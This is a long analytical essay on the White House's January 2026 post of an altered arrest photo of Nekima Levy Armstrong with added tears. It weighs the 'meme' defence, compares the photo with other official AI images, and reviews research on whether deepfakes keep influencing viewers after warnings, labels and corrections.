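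A fair test would mix the altered photo with genuine arrest photos and show them to a representative group of people who had never seen Noem's version and were not shown it. Carrasco would be wrong about this kind of image if most of them identified the altered photo and also accepted the genuine ones. Accepting the genuine ones matters because someone who calls every picture fake will catch all the fakes without being able to tell the difference. Researchers call the ability to believe true items more than false ones discernment, and general suspicion can rise while discernment stays the same.

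### Damage to photography and the historical record

The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) issued its statement on 23 January. According to PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images*, the association objects to any edit that changes what a scene contains, distorts its context or gives "a false impression", above all when a government publishes the result. Its code of ethics forbids changing a photograph's content in any way that deceives the public. The association said such changes weaken trust in visual media and damage the historical record, at a time when the government also dismisses truthful images as "fake news".

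The NPPA's code formally applies to its members, and White House staff never agreed to it. The photo was probably not journalism either, since it seems to have come from an agent's phone. The NPPA judged the government by a professional standard, which is reasonable if the government hands out pictures that newspapers print as news.

The association has also objected when Democrats were responsible, which makes its 2026 statement hard to dismiss as partisan. In 2013 it joined the White House News Photographers Association in a statement about an altered photo of the Democratic women of the new Congress, according to the University of Georgia's *NPPA, WHNPA Statement on Congressional Photo*.

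Farid expected people to doubt the government's pictures, whereas the NPPA feared they would doubt photographs in general, including those its members take. The NPPA would be wrong if people who learned about the altered photo became more suspicious of official photos but not of news photos. They might even value press photographers more, since newspapers helped expose the edit.

The Society of American Archivists' code of ethics forbids archivists to alter records "to conceal facts or distort evidence" and requires them to document any action that may change a record. The society quoted the code in response to an earlier case, in which the National Archives had exhibited a doctored photo of the 2017 Women's March. Historians can still use an altered picture if the change is documented. The White House did not document its change, so a researcher who finds only its post in fifty years would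 have an accurate record of what the White House published but not of the arrest.

The damage here is probably small, because so many news organisations published both versions together. The SPJ committee raised a greater risk, that people will republish the image "stripped of context". Some confusion has already appeared in print. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that condemned the doctored picture said officials had released it on Noem's account as well as the White House's, but Noem had posted the original.

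### The case for independent recordings

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued in *Beware*, a post of 27 January, that the public might never have known what the arrest looked like if the administration had not "ham-handedly" released the retouched photo after the real one. It concluded that the law must protect Americans' right to record the police and other law enforcement officers. Without independent records, EFF wrote, "there's no way to contradict the government's lies".

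Taken literally, that last claim is too strong, since the picture that exposed the White House's alteration came from a member of the president's cabinet. The argument is much better as a warning that next time officials may publish only the altered version.

The shootings of Good and Pretti support EFF's position more directly. According to a column in the Santa Barbara Independent, the BBC and The New York Times combined the collected footage of each shooting into a detailed analysis. Several recordings from different positions are hard to fake consistently, and investigators can check each against the others.

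But the same columnist had heard from friends in technology that AI would soon be able to produce equally convincing sets of false viewpoints, and thought that in the right hands it already could. Another weakness is that people can reject a genuine recording as AI, as some viewers of the Pretti video did, according to Rose. A right to record gives people evidence but doesn't ensure that others will accept it, which is why Rose wanted cameras and phones to seal a picture with authenticity data when they take it.

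EFF then asked whether the administration also alters photos of the president to make him look healthier, or military images to create a pretext for war. It offered no evidence that either had happened. The questions are a good example of what Farid predicted, because the White House's alteration of one picture led EFF to wonder about others.

The group has usually urged caution about laws against false images, and it did not ask for new legislation here. It said the government "can and should put an end to this practice on its own", and added that any reputable news organisation would fire an employee who altered a photo this way.

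### The darkened skin

Levy Armstrong is Black, and several observers thought her skin looked darker in the altered photo. The Guardian said so on the day of the arrest, in a passage copied in the forum thread. The Philadelphia Inquirer's columnist wrote more cautiously that her face "appears to have been darkened". Anyone with both files can check this by measuring the same patches of skin in each.

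EFF argued that "the only reason to darken an arrestee's skin" would be to reinforce colourist stereotypes and stoke racial prejudice. Colourism is prejudice against people with darker skin, and it can occur within a racial group as well as between groups.

EFF cited as precedent Time magazine's 1994 cover of O.J. Simpson, the former football star accused of murdering his ex-wife and her friend. Time's artist had darkened the police mugshot. Newsweek ran the same mugshot that week without darkening it, which made the difference easy to see. Critics accused Time of making a Black defendant look more sinister. Its managing editor replied that neither the magazine nor the artist had intended any racial meaning.

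The cases are similar in that both pictures showed a Black person newly under arrest, and the public noticed the changes because unaltered copies were in circulation. However, Time was a private magazine, and its artist had plainly chosen to darken the picture. In Levy Armstrong's case, a generative tool may have darkened her skin without anyone requesting it. EFF's "only reason" claim does not account for that possibility.

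To help test whether the darkening was deliberate, someone could give the photo Noem posted to the image tools available in January, ask them many times to add only tears, and measure the skin tone in each result. If the tools regularly darkened Levy Armstrong's face by a similar amount, her darker skin in the altered photo would be weak evidence of a deliberate choice. If they almost never did, EFF's reading would become much more likely, although an editor could still have changed the overall brightness for some other reason.

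Even an accidental change could do the harm EFF described, because viewers respond to the picture without knowing what instructions produced it. The White House also had the original and could have compared the two before posting. EFF compared the picture to Nazi cartoons of Jews and American wartime cartoons of Japanese people, which demeaned their subjects but were not presented as photographs. The comparison is therefore about humiliation and adds no evidence that the White House meant to deceive. Humiliation is easier to show, because someone altered the photo to make a Black civil rights lawyer appear to be sobbing, and the White House published it under the word "ARRESTED".

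## The White House's claim that the photo was a meme

White House staff never denied altering the photo. They called it a meme, which is an image or phrase people share online, usually as an inside joke.

Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, gave the main reply on the afternoon of the arrest. He reshared the altered photo, according to AFP's *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026). Addressing people who "feel the need to reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes", he wrote, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." At that point Levy Armstrong had been in custody for a few hours, and no court had convicted her of anything.

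Dorr's January reply, which opened with "YET AGAIN", defended a realistic photo in much the same way he had earlier defended a cartoon. In spring 2025, people objected to the White House's cartoon of Virginia Basora-Gonzalez crying in handcuffs. The Guardian Nigeria's *Meme politics* reported that Dorr reposted it and vowed that "the arrests will continue. The memes will continue".

Abigail Jackson, the deputy press secretary, mocked the people asking questions. She wrote, "uM, eXCuSe mE??? iS tHAt DiGiTAlLy AlTeReD?!?!?!?!?!", in a post quoted by the Daily Herald, mixing capitals as people do online to imitate a whining voice. A spokesperson told NOTUS that the account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message". The White House did not explain the joke in any of these replies, or say whether staff had expected viewers to know that the tears were false.

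### The case for the defence

The White House offered a slogan and very little argument, but one can build a reasonable defence from what other people said.

By January 2026 the White House's account had a well-known style. When critics complained about its memes in July 2025, the White House replied, "Nowhere in the Constitution does it say we can't post banger memes", according to NDTV. Before the Armstrong photo, it had also posted pictures of Basora-Gonzalez and Congressman Jimmy Gomez in tears. A regular follower who saw another of the administration's opponents sobbing might well have recognised a running joke.

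Zach Henry, the Republican communications consultant, told Huamani that people who are "terminally online" would see the White House's AI-edited imagery in general and "instantly recognize it as a meme". Grandparents might not, he said, but they would ask their children or grandchildren about it "because it looks real". If Henry is right, the confusion is brief and helps the picture spread by getting people to talk about it.

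Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame compared edited political images with newspaper cartoons. He told AFP that such images are now "commonplace in partisan politics", where people use them to humiliate opponents or make exaggerated statements that appeal to their own side. Some of Trump's rivals have adopted similar methods. But Scheirer said he saw "a notable lack of decorum" when the images come from official government channels.

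A defender could add that the post's main claim was true, since agents had arrested Levy Armstrong over the church protest. They could also point out that cartoonists have long drawn politicians crying when they hadn't, and nobody accuses the cartoonists of faking evidence.

### Whether the word "meme" answers the criticism

Henry's argument about grandparents is most convincing for pictures that are unlikely to fool them. A video of the president bombing protesters from a jet is odd enough to make someone ask what it means. The altered photo looks like an ordinary news picture of an arrest, so a viewer who had not seen Noem's version had little reason to ask about it.

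His claim about people who are always online is more plausible, but someone can recognise an edit without getting the joke. InsiderWire, the pro-Trump account whose reply Mediaite collected, congratulated the White House and then asked why it had used an AI photo. The writer had spotted the fake, but seems to have wondered why the White House hadn't used a real picture. This is only one account, but its writer is the kind of viewer Henry had in mind.

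David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell, thought the White House called the picture a meme to present it as a joke, like its earlier cartoons. He told Huamani that this "presumably aims to shield them from criticism for posting manipulated media". He found the purpose of the altered photo "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoons.

Rand was inferring a motive, as his "presumably" shows. The timing fits his explanation, because the White House called the picture a meme only after people had noticed the edit. *Deepfakes and Satire Report Released*, a summary of a study by the human rights group WITNESS and researchers at MIT, describes a pattern of people pleading "just joking!" after a video has circulated and caused harm. A more innocent possibility is that White House staff call nearly everything they post a meme, and Dorr used the office's normal word without thinking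 much about it.

Calling the photo a meme doesn't answer the criticism, even if Dorr was sincere. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024), a study of AI visuals in that year's presidential election, points out that a meme is a format while generative AI is a means of production, so a picture can be both a meme and a deepfake. The study also observes that people traditionally make memes from existing images with little editing, often frames from comics or popular films. Viewers who know the original image can see what was added. In this case, the original photo had been public for only half an hour, so many viewers may not have seen it.

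The comparison with newspaper cartoons has a similar weakness. Readers can see that a cartoon is a drawing, so they don't treat it as evidence that a politician cried. The White House used a real photo of the arrest and changed little except Levy Armstrong's face. An essay in Documentary magazine argues that satire works only if the audience already knows the truth and can see how the joke departs from it. People who had seen Noem's post that morning knew that Levy Armstrong had looked calm, but others simply saw a distraught woman.

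The same essay describes satire as a way to expose the absurdity of power. A government mocking a woman it has just handcuffed is doing nearly the opposite, which may be part of what Scheirer meant by a lack of decorum. However, a cruel joke can still be recognisable as a joke. The objections that the White House humiliated Levy Armstrong and that it misled people about her are separate, and answering one would not answer the other.

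### Four pictures compared

Trump and the White House had posted many joking images before January 2026. Comparing the altered photo with three of them helps show what can be defended as a meme.

| | Fighter-jet video, October 2025 | Cartoon of Basora-Gonzalez, March 2025 | Obama arrest video, July 2025 | Altered photo, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | Absurd events | Obvious drawing | Realistic arrest scenes with comic music | Realistic and plausible |
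| **Use of real pictures** | Depicts a real influencer in an invented event | Redraws a real arrest | Real clips, then an invented arrest | Real arrest photo with a changed face |
| **Labelling** | Creator's watermark | None, but the style is a clear signal | Creator's watermark, no disclaimer | None |
| **Factual caption** | None | None, but posted under a factual account of the arrest | None, but opens with real politicians speaking | "ARRESTED", her name and the reason |
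| **Channel** | Trump's Truth Social account | White House X account | Trump's Truth Social account | White House X account |

Trump posted the fighter-jet video on 18 October 2025, the day of the nationwide "No Kings" protests against his presidency. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump posts AI video of himself showering protesters with brown liquid*, he wears a crown in the video and flies a jet marked "King Trump", which drops what looks like feces on protesters and on Harry Sisson, a liberal influencer. The Express Tribune's *AI-generated 'King Trump' dumps on ‘No Kings’ protestors from fighter jet* noted that the clip lasts 19 seconds and has its creator's watermark. A White House account called Rapid Response 47 reposted it with laughing emojis.

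Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, defended Trump over the video by saying that he was "using satire to make a point", according to Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025). Hany Farid, who accused the White House of "distorting facts" with the altered photo, found the video distasteful but not deceptive.

Farid's distinction doesn't depend on how realistic an image looks. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of AI content on TikTok and Instagram, found that most of the AI satire of authority figures was photorealistic, but its subject matter was too implausible to pass as real. The same is true of the fighter-jet video, since few people would believe that the president had dropped sewage on Times Square even if the graphics were better.

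The cartoon of Basora-Gonzalez is a harder case for critics of the altered photo, because the same official account posted it and it also shows a woman crying during her arrest. ICE (2025) announced the arrest on 13 March. Five days later the White House posted that "She wept when taken into custody (picture attached)", as quoted by the Latin Times, and it later posted the cartoon as a reply. By the White House's account, the cartoon changed how the scene looked but showed a real reaction. The altered photo still looked like a photograph, but Levy Armstrong's tears were invented.

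In May 2025, eight months before the White House posted the altered photo, the *Columbia Journalism Review* described the cartoon as an expression of "absolute state power over a real person", again a complaint about cruelty. The same article judged that the AI content Trump shared had mostly been "obviously, cartoonishly fake" and so hadn't really misled anyone, but it warned that his use of such images could easily escalate.

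The video of Barack Obama's supposed arrest is the hardest to classify as either a meme or a deception. It begins with real clips of Obama and other Democrats declaring that "no one is above the law", then shows FBI agents handcuffing him in the Oval Office and ends with him in a cell. NDTV's *Donald Trump Posts AI Video Of Barack Obama's Arrest* pointed out that Trump shared it with no disclaimer. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had already claimed that Obama's administration took part in a "treasonous conspiracy" against Trump, so some Trump supporters may have been expecting an arrest.

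But the full video has several signs that it is a joke. Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character popular with parts of Trump's movement, appears in clown make-up and honks a red nose, according to SAN's *Trump posts AI-generated video of Obama’s arrest amid Gabbard’s claims*. TheWrap's *Trump Goes on Meme Spree, Shares AI Video of Obama Getting Arrested* identified the music as the theme from the sitcom *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, followed by "YMCA". Ford (2025), in Deutsche Welle's *Why does Donald Trump keep sharing AI fakes?*, observed that the video also carries the watermark of the small TikTok account that made it.

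Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy programme MediaWise, told Ford that such content is "not designed to deceive the viewer; it's designed to push a political message". He called it "rage bait", meant to please supporters by upsetting opponents. That seems right for the whole video, but a silent ten-second excerpt of the handcuffing would have almost none of the comic signals, and viewers could tell it was fake only from the unlikeliness of the event.

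The altered photo had no signs of being a joke, and it did not show an event that viewers could easily rule out. Only Levy Armstrong's expression was false, and most people did not otherwise know how she had looked that morning.

Whether a picture is deceptive depends on whether an ordinary viewer could tell from the post itself and common knowledge that the event or detail was invented. Viewers could tell with the fighter-jet video and the cartoon, and probably with the full Obama video. With the altered photo, they generally could not unless they had seen the original. None of the five criteria is enough by itself to make a picture deceptive. Like the altered photo, the cartoon came from the White House's X account without a label, and the Obama video used real footage.

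The doctored portrait of Gomez helps confirm that the problem with the arrest photo is the lack of any sign that it was a joke. The Gomez picture, which Common Dreams described, was also a real photograph with added tears, but its formal pose and mocking nickname showed that it was a joke, so the account's staff evidently knew how to make that clear.

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, drawing on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. It sorts AI portrayals of candidates by whether they are flattering or derogatory and whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden. It calls an obvious attack a "deep roast" and reserves "deepfake" for a derogatory portrayal that hides its use of AI. The fighter-jet video and the cartoon are deep roasts. If the White House made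 the altered photo with AI, it is a deepfake even in this narrow sense.

The Indian creators they interviewed often made the use of AI obvious, partly because they feared legal trouble or damage to their reputations. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, described making a picture of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it wasn't real, and believed it still delivered its message. His account suggests that the White House could have mocked Levy Armstrong without making the picture look like a record of her arrest. It doesn't prove that an obvious fake persuades as well as a hidden one, since his picture was flattering and he offered no measurements.

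### Ambiguity as a method

Poe's law is the internet adage that without a clear signal of the author's intent, some readers will mistake a parody of extreme views for a sincere statement of them. It generalises a remark Nathan Poe made in 2005 during an argument about creationism on a Christian forum. He wrote that nobody could parody a creationist without someone taking it seriously, unless the author added a winking smiley or some other blatant sign of humour.

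Poe's law is an adage, not an empirical finding, but it applies here because the White House posted the altered photo without a clear sign of humor, such as the laughing emojis on the fighter-jet video. Dorr mentioned memes almost three hours later, from a different account, and many people who saw the photo would never have seen his post.

The case also differs from the one Poe described. A parodist of creationism doesn't hold the views in the parody, whereas the White House did approve of the arrest and regard Levy Armstrong as an agitator. The uncertainty was about a fact, whether she had cried. A politician can be sincere about the message and still use a joke to make a false claim about what happened.

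Ambiguity about whether a picture is a joke is useful to whoever posts it. Viewers who believe this one will think that a prominent activist lost her composure when agents arrested her. If someone shows that it was altered, the staff can say that it was only a meme and that their critics have no sense of humour. WITNESS had described comedy used in this way as "both a sword and a shield". The Guardian Nigeria traced the White House's style to "shitposting", a habit from the forum 4chan of posting things to shock, offend or derail a discussion with absurdity. None of this proves that the staff planned the ambiguity.

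Some scholars and journalists discuss these posts as "slopaganda". Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) coined the word in *Slopaganda* to mean unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They worry mainly about volume, speed and personalisation, because AI can produce a different message for each group of voters. In May 2026, deepfake expert Henry Ajder told The Irish Times (2026) that Trump had taken "a headfirst dive" into slopaganda.

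The term fits the stream of posts better than it fits the altered photo. The White House made one careful change to a real picture and showed everybody the same result. That is closer to a dog whistle, a message with a special meaning for insiders. Klincewicz and colleagues mention that older media could already carry such messages.

Research on slopaganda contradicts the meme defence's assumption that a joke can't also be propaganda. Klincewicz and colleagues agree with other scholars that propaganda need not be false. In Axios' *The first AI-era war is a "slopaganda" battle to control memes* (2026), Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab called attention "the most important, valuable currency" and said that instantly recognisable images can reach people who don't follow politics. New Lines argued that posts the media describe as memes let Trump "mythologize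 his own acts". A meme that spreads beyond an account's usual audience will reach many people who don't know the account's running jokes.

### Who answers for viewers who took it as real

One person can take an image as a joke while another takes it as a record of what happened. Someone who had just seen Noem's photo when they looked at the post on 22 January might have laughed at an obvious edit. Someone who had heard only that there had been an arrest might have wrongly believed that Levy Armstrong had sobbed. Both interpretations would have been sensible, given what each person knew.

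The White House knew about the edit before anyone else did and could have disclosed it with a few words in the caption. Axios ended its 2025 article on Trump's AI memes by concluding that it was now up to Americans to get better at identifying deepfakes. That is sensible advice about fakes from strangers, who may be anonymous or abroad, but a poor excuse for a government that alters a photo and leaves the public to find out.

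A serious objection to requiring labels on satire is that a label can spoil a joke and the rules can catch legitimate parody. The essay in Documentary magazine recalled an earlier warning from the WITNESS and MIT project that automated moderation could remove satire along with harmful deepfakes. This matters most for comedians and ordinary users, who could lose their posts or accounts through a platform's mistake, and less for a White House that chooses to label its own pictures.

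Political attacks can also carry AI labels. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee put only a small AI watermark on its video of Chuck Schumer, which paired fabricated footage with a real quotation, Axios reported. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) cautions that a label is only valuable if people notice and understand it. The paper also offers a sensible test of which edits matter: whether AI "materially changes the communicative status of content". Brightening a dark photo usually wouldn't do that, but adding tears to an arrest photo does, because viewers no longer have a record of how the person behaved.

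NOTUS reported that no federal law regulates nonconsensual altered images in general, although the Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate ones. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that current First Amendment doctrine protects AI-generated political misinformation despite its harms, and that courts would probably strike down laws telling platforms how to moderate it. If so, it would be hard to hold a private meme-maker or X responsible for misleading viewers. But these limits apply to what governments may do to other people's speech, and they don't prevent the White House from labelling its own.

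The White House also relies on people treating some of its pictures as evidence, such as the photos of ICE detainees that its spokesperson vouched for. If it wants the public to accept some official photos as records and enjoy others as jokes, its staff have to say which are which, because they are often the only people who know.

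## Experiments on fakes that viewers know to be fake

By the afternoon of 22 January, anyone following the news could see the original photo beside the altered one and learn that Levy Armstrong had not been crying. James O'Donnell argued in MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that a fake can still influence people after they learn it is fake. He drew on this case and on a study published that January, in which people watched a faked confession after reading a warning that it was fake.

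O'Donnell's claim is about people who know of the edit. Someone who saw the altered photo without hearing that it was false would naturally go on believing that Levy Armstrong had sobbed. It is harder to say whether people who have seen both pictures still think of her as weaker or more distraught than they would if the White House had never posted its version.

### Why false information can outlast a correction

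Psychologists call the effect that false information has on people's judgement after they learn it is false "continued influence". In a typical experiment, participants read that a warehouse caught fire and that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials there. A later message withdraws the claim about the materials. When researchers then ask why the fire spread so quickly, participants often mention the materials anyway (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025, *Did he or didn't he?*).

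One theory is that people build a mental model of an event, and that retracting the stated cause leaves a gap in it. The gap is uncomfortable, so they may prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct but incomplete one. In some experiments, the effect disappeared when participants received another explanation for the fire, such as arson.

Memory may also play a part, because people can remember a striking picture better than the correction. Familiar things tend to feel true. Nash, in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* (2018), describes research in which people became more likely to accept false statements after repeated exposure, even if they had known at first that they were untrue.

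An emotional impression may also survive after the belief behind it has gone. Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at portraits, each preceded by the word "REAL" or "FAKE". All the portraits were genuine photographs. Participants rated smiles as less positive when they believed them to be fake, and those smiles did not produce the usual early brain responses. Angry faces produced the usual responses whichever word came before them.

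This is some evidence that negative expressions keep their effect when people think they are fake, but the study included no sad or crying faces. Anger can signal a threat, so people may react to it before considering whether it is real, but they might not react to tears the same way.

In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) put true and false labels on real and AI-generated portraits. The labels changed how people's eyes moved over the pictures, but not a brain signal associated with emotional engagement. The experiment had only 30 participants, so it could easily have missed a small emotional effect.

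### Clark and Lewandowsky's faked confessions

O'Donnell relied on a study by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They ran three experiments and registered their predictions before collecting the data. In the first two, American participants watched a 60-second video, apparently from a hidden camera, in which a fictional local government official named John Carter admitted in a bar that he had taken a bribe. To make the deepfake, the researchers filmed one actor and replaced his face with another's.

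Before watching the deepfake, some participants read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist or received no warning. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". They also rated whether the video was a deepfake, and explained both answers in their own words. Someone who knows that a confession is fake and has no other evidence should choose a rating close to 0.

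The third experiment used British participants and a less serious offence. In a two-minute video made with generative AI, a fictional vegan influencer called Amelia Palmer confessed to eating meat. The researchers had no control group this time, so they could compare warned viewers only with people who heard a confession without a warning, or with the midpoint of the scale.

| Average guilt rating | Experiment 1 (175 people) | Experiment 2 (275 people) | Experiment 3 (223 people) |
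|---|---|---|---|
| **Real confession, no warning** | Not tested | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| **Deepfake, generic warning** | Not tested | 0.73 | Not tested |
| **Deepfake, specific warning** | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| **Warned viewers of the deepfake who thought it was fake** | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| **Control video, confession inaudible** | −0.40 | −0.29 | Not tested |

The specific warning reduced the deepfake's influence but did not remove it. In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14. The warning narrowed the gap between them and the control group by a little over 60%.

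Clark and Lewandowsky measured the remaining influence with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the answers. Warned viewers rated Carter guiltier than the control group did, and by the usual standards the effect was large in the first experiment (d = 0.96) and medium in the second (d = 0.60). In the third, warned viewers of the deepfake were less convinced of Palmer's guilt than unwarned viewers of the real confession (d = 0.53), but their average rating was still above the midpoint.

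O'Donnell's argument depends on the viewers who accepted that the video was fake. About half of them still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still used the confession as evidence of guilt. The figures were 21 of 47 in the second experiment, counting people who had read either warning, and 15 of 30 in the third.

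In the first experiment, warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did (d = 1.02).

Some of the participants described as knowing the video was fake may have been unsure. Clark and Lewandowsky combined "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" when they sorted the answers, so the people they counted as believing the warning seem to include some who thought only that the video was maybe a deepfake. Those people could reasonably give some weight to a confession that might be real. The second experiment's estimate of the effect among viewers who believed the warning is also imprecise, with a plausible range from almost nothing (0.03) to large (0.85).

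The attention check may also have increased the apparent influence. Viewers of Carter's confession had to remember where he said the money was hidden, and the researchers excluded those who got it wrong. Failed checks removed 29 people from the first experiment and 49 from the second. Someone who stopped listening because the warning said the video was fake would have been especially likely to fail.

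Clark and Lewandowsky themselves raise a more basic difficulty, which they call "nested fiction". Carter doesn't exist, so participants had to imagine that he was real but his confession was fake. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, as people do when a character in a film commits a crime. None of the written explanations suggested this confusion, which is reassuring, but participants who hadn't noticed the problem would have had no reason to mention it.

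### Attacking the speaker's credibility

In August 2026, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, tested whether a warning works better if viewers also have a reason to distrust the person speaking. Their paper, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Each group had about 250 people, compared with between 34 and 100 in the earlier study.

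Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman on a podcast claimed to have seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, driving away. Some viewers first read that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was likely false. A control group saw no video.

In the first experiment, the woman spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. British participants who heard the Indian accent were slightly more convinced that Whittaker was guilty. Spearing and colleagues had expected them to find that accent less credible, because earlier research had found such a prejudice. The British accent may have been less convincing because its familiarity made flaws in the artificial voice easier to notice.

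In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction reduced belief in Whittaker's guilt, with a larger effect size than the warning (0.103 against 0.060).

But the warning reduced guilt ratings much less when the introduction presented the woman as a fraudster (0.010) than when it presented her as a doctor (0.064), perhaps because people who already distrusted her believed less to begin with. Even together, the warning and the attack on her character removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. In both experiments, every group that saw the video thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did.

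Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants kept relying on the accusation because they had no other suspect. This is another example of a gap in the mental model, because the warning told participants to disregard their only answer to who was driving.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether distrust of the White House would weaken the altered photo's effect on viewers. Spearing and colleagues discredited the woman shown in the deepfake, but the altered photo shows its victim, Levy Armstrong. An experiment that discredited whoever made the fake would be a closer comparison, and they recommend this for future research.

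### Doctored photos and AI labels

The experiment most like the White House's edit is older and didn't involve AI. Nash showed 203 people in Britain a photo of the 2012 Olympic torch relay. Some saw the real photo. Others saw a version in which an artist had added protest signs and riot police, and the runner's jubilant face had become a worried one. A third group saw the doctored version with a prominent note that it had been "Photoshopped".

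Compared with people who saw the real photo, both other groups gave different answers to three of nine questions, including how many spectators were protesters and how smoothly the relay had gone. The note made no detectable difference. In a separate check, 27 of 32 people could recall roughly what it said, so most participants had probably noticed it. Nash then ran two experiments with pictures of the 2011 royal wedding and found similar effects even when the editing was deliberately bad, with one police motorcycle missing its front wheel.

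The effects were small, and the questions were about the event rather than the runner. The note also didn't specify what the artist had changed, and Nash acknowledged that someone could have assumed it referred to the colours. Reports about Levy Armstrong's photo were much more informative, since many said that the tears were false and printed the original.

More recent research on images has mostly tested labels. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated pictures, such as one of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. One of the researchers, David Rand, later questioned the White House's use of the word "meme".

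Every kind of label reduced belief in the posts' claims, by an average of about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. In the first of the study's two experiments, the "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and the "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. The "manipulated" label also made people less likely to say they would share the post, while the "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on this.

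This is a mildly encouraging sign for the Community Note on the White House's post, which described the picture as "digitally altered" and linked to the original. But Wittenberg and colleagues compared labelled pictures only with unlabelled ones. Without a group that saw no picture, they couldn't tell how much the labelled pictures still influenced people. Some participants also said they had missed the label at first, and people would probably miss it more often in a busy social media feed.

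A label about who made something can also fail because viewers don't think it matters. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans took part and read AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved their views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Labels naming an AI or a human expert as the author made no significant difference, although 92% of the people who saw one believed it. Ignoring the label may be reasonable, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. But a photo's value as evidence of an arrest depends on where it came from.

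Knowing that a picture is fake can even turn viewers against the sender's cause. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* reports this effect among people who suspected that AI had made pictures of floods, wildfires or hurricanes. Some people who learned about the altered photo may also have felt more sympathy for Levy Armstrong. O'Donnell could be right that a fake still affects people after it is exposed, even if the effect isn't the one its maker wanted.

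### How far this applies to Levy Armstrong

The faked confessions were false evidence of wrongdoing, whereas the altered photo misrepresented how Levy Armstrong behaved when agents arrested her. The photo's most likely lasting effect is on people's impression of her character, and research on impressions of people gives more reason to hope that corrections work.

Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments, each with about 300 Americans, who read 27 statements about a fictional man called John. One statement accused him of something bad, such as kicking his dog in the head or having an affair with his best friend's wife. Some participants later saw a message withdrawing that claim. In two of the experiments, the withdrawn claim had no detectable effect on how likeable John seemed. In the experiment about the dog, it still made him seem less likeable, by about a fifth as much as when it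 wasn't withdrawn. The combined results were inconclusive, so a small lasting effect remains possible.

Those corrections came after the false claim, as the reports on the altered photo did, whereas Clark and Lewandowsky gave their warnings beforehand. A later correction isn't necessarily weaker, even though people have already formed an impression. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), an earlier study led by Spearing, correcting an AI-written article after people had read it reduced their reliance on it, but an advance warning alone did not. The difference in timing therefore doesn't clearly make O'Donnell's argument weaker or stronger.

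A more important difference is that people who rejected the White House's picture could look at Noem's original and see a calm face. Participants who rejected Carter's confession still had no evidence about whether he had taken a bribe, and those who rejected the accusation against Whittaker still didn't know who had been driving. If gaps in a mental model cause continued influence, seeing the original should be an unusually effective correction. None of these experiments tested this by showing people the original next to the fake.

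However, a side-by-side comparison also repeats the false face, sometimes showing it to people who had never seen it. If familiarity is the main cause of continued influence, news reports that printed both pictures may have helped fix the sobbing face in readers' memories. The benefit of showing the truth probably outweighs this risk, but that judgement is based on theory and has not been tested.

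Levy Armstrong was also a real person in a political dispute. People who already knew her had other information to rely on, unlike participants judging Carter, but many Americans first heard of her that day. Political loyalty could make the false impression last longer among her opponents. Mickelberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Thorson in which a false claim about a politician's donations kept hurting the politician's reputation after a correction, but only among supporters of the other party.

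A warning's effect may also fade with time. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants answered within minutes of reading the warning, while people may form opinions of Levy Armstrong months after seeing the photo. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a 2021 study by Grady, Ditto and Loftus, which found that warnings about fake news helped briefly but people's bias later returned.

O'Donnell's general point is well supported, since fakes often keep some influence over people who know they are fake. It plausibly applies to this photo, but that hasn't been tested, and the large effects of the confession videos are a poor guide to the size of any effect here. Given the research on impressions of people and the availability of the original photo, the lasting effect on people who saw a clear correction was probably small.

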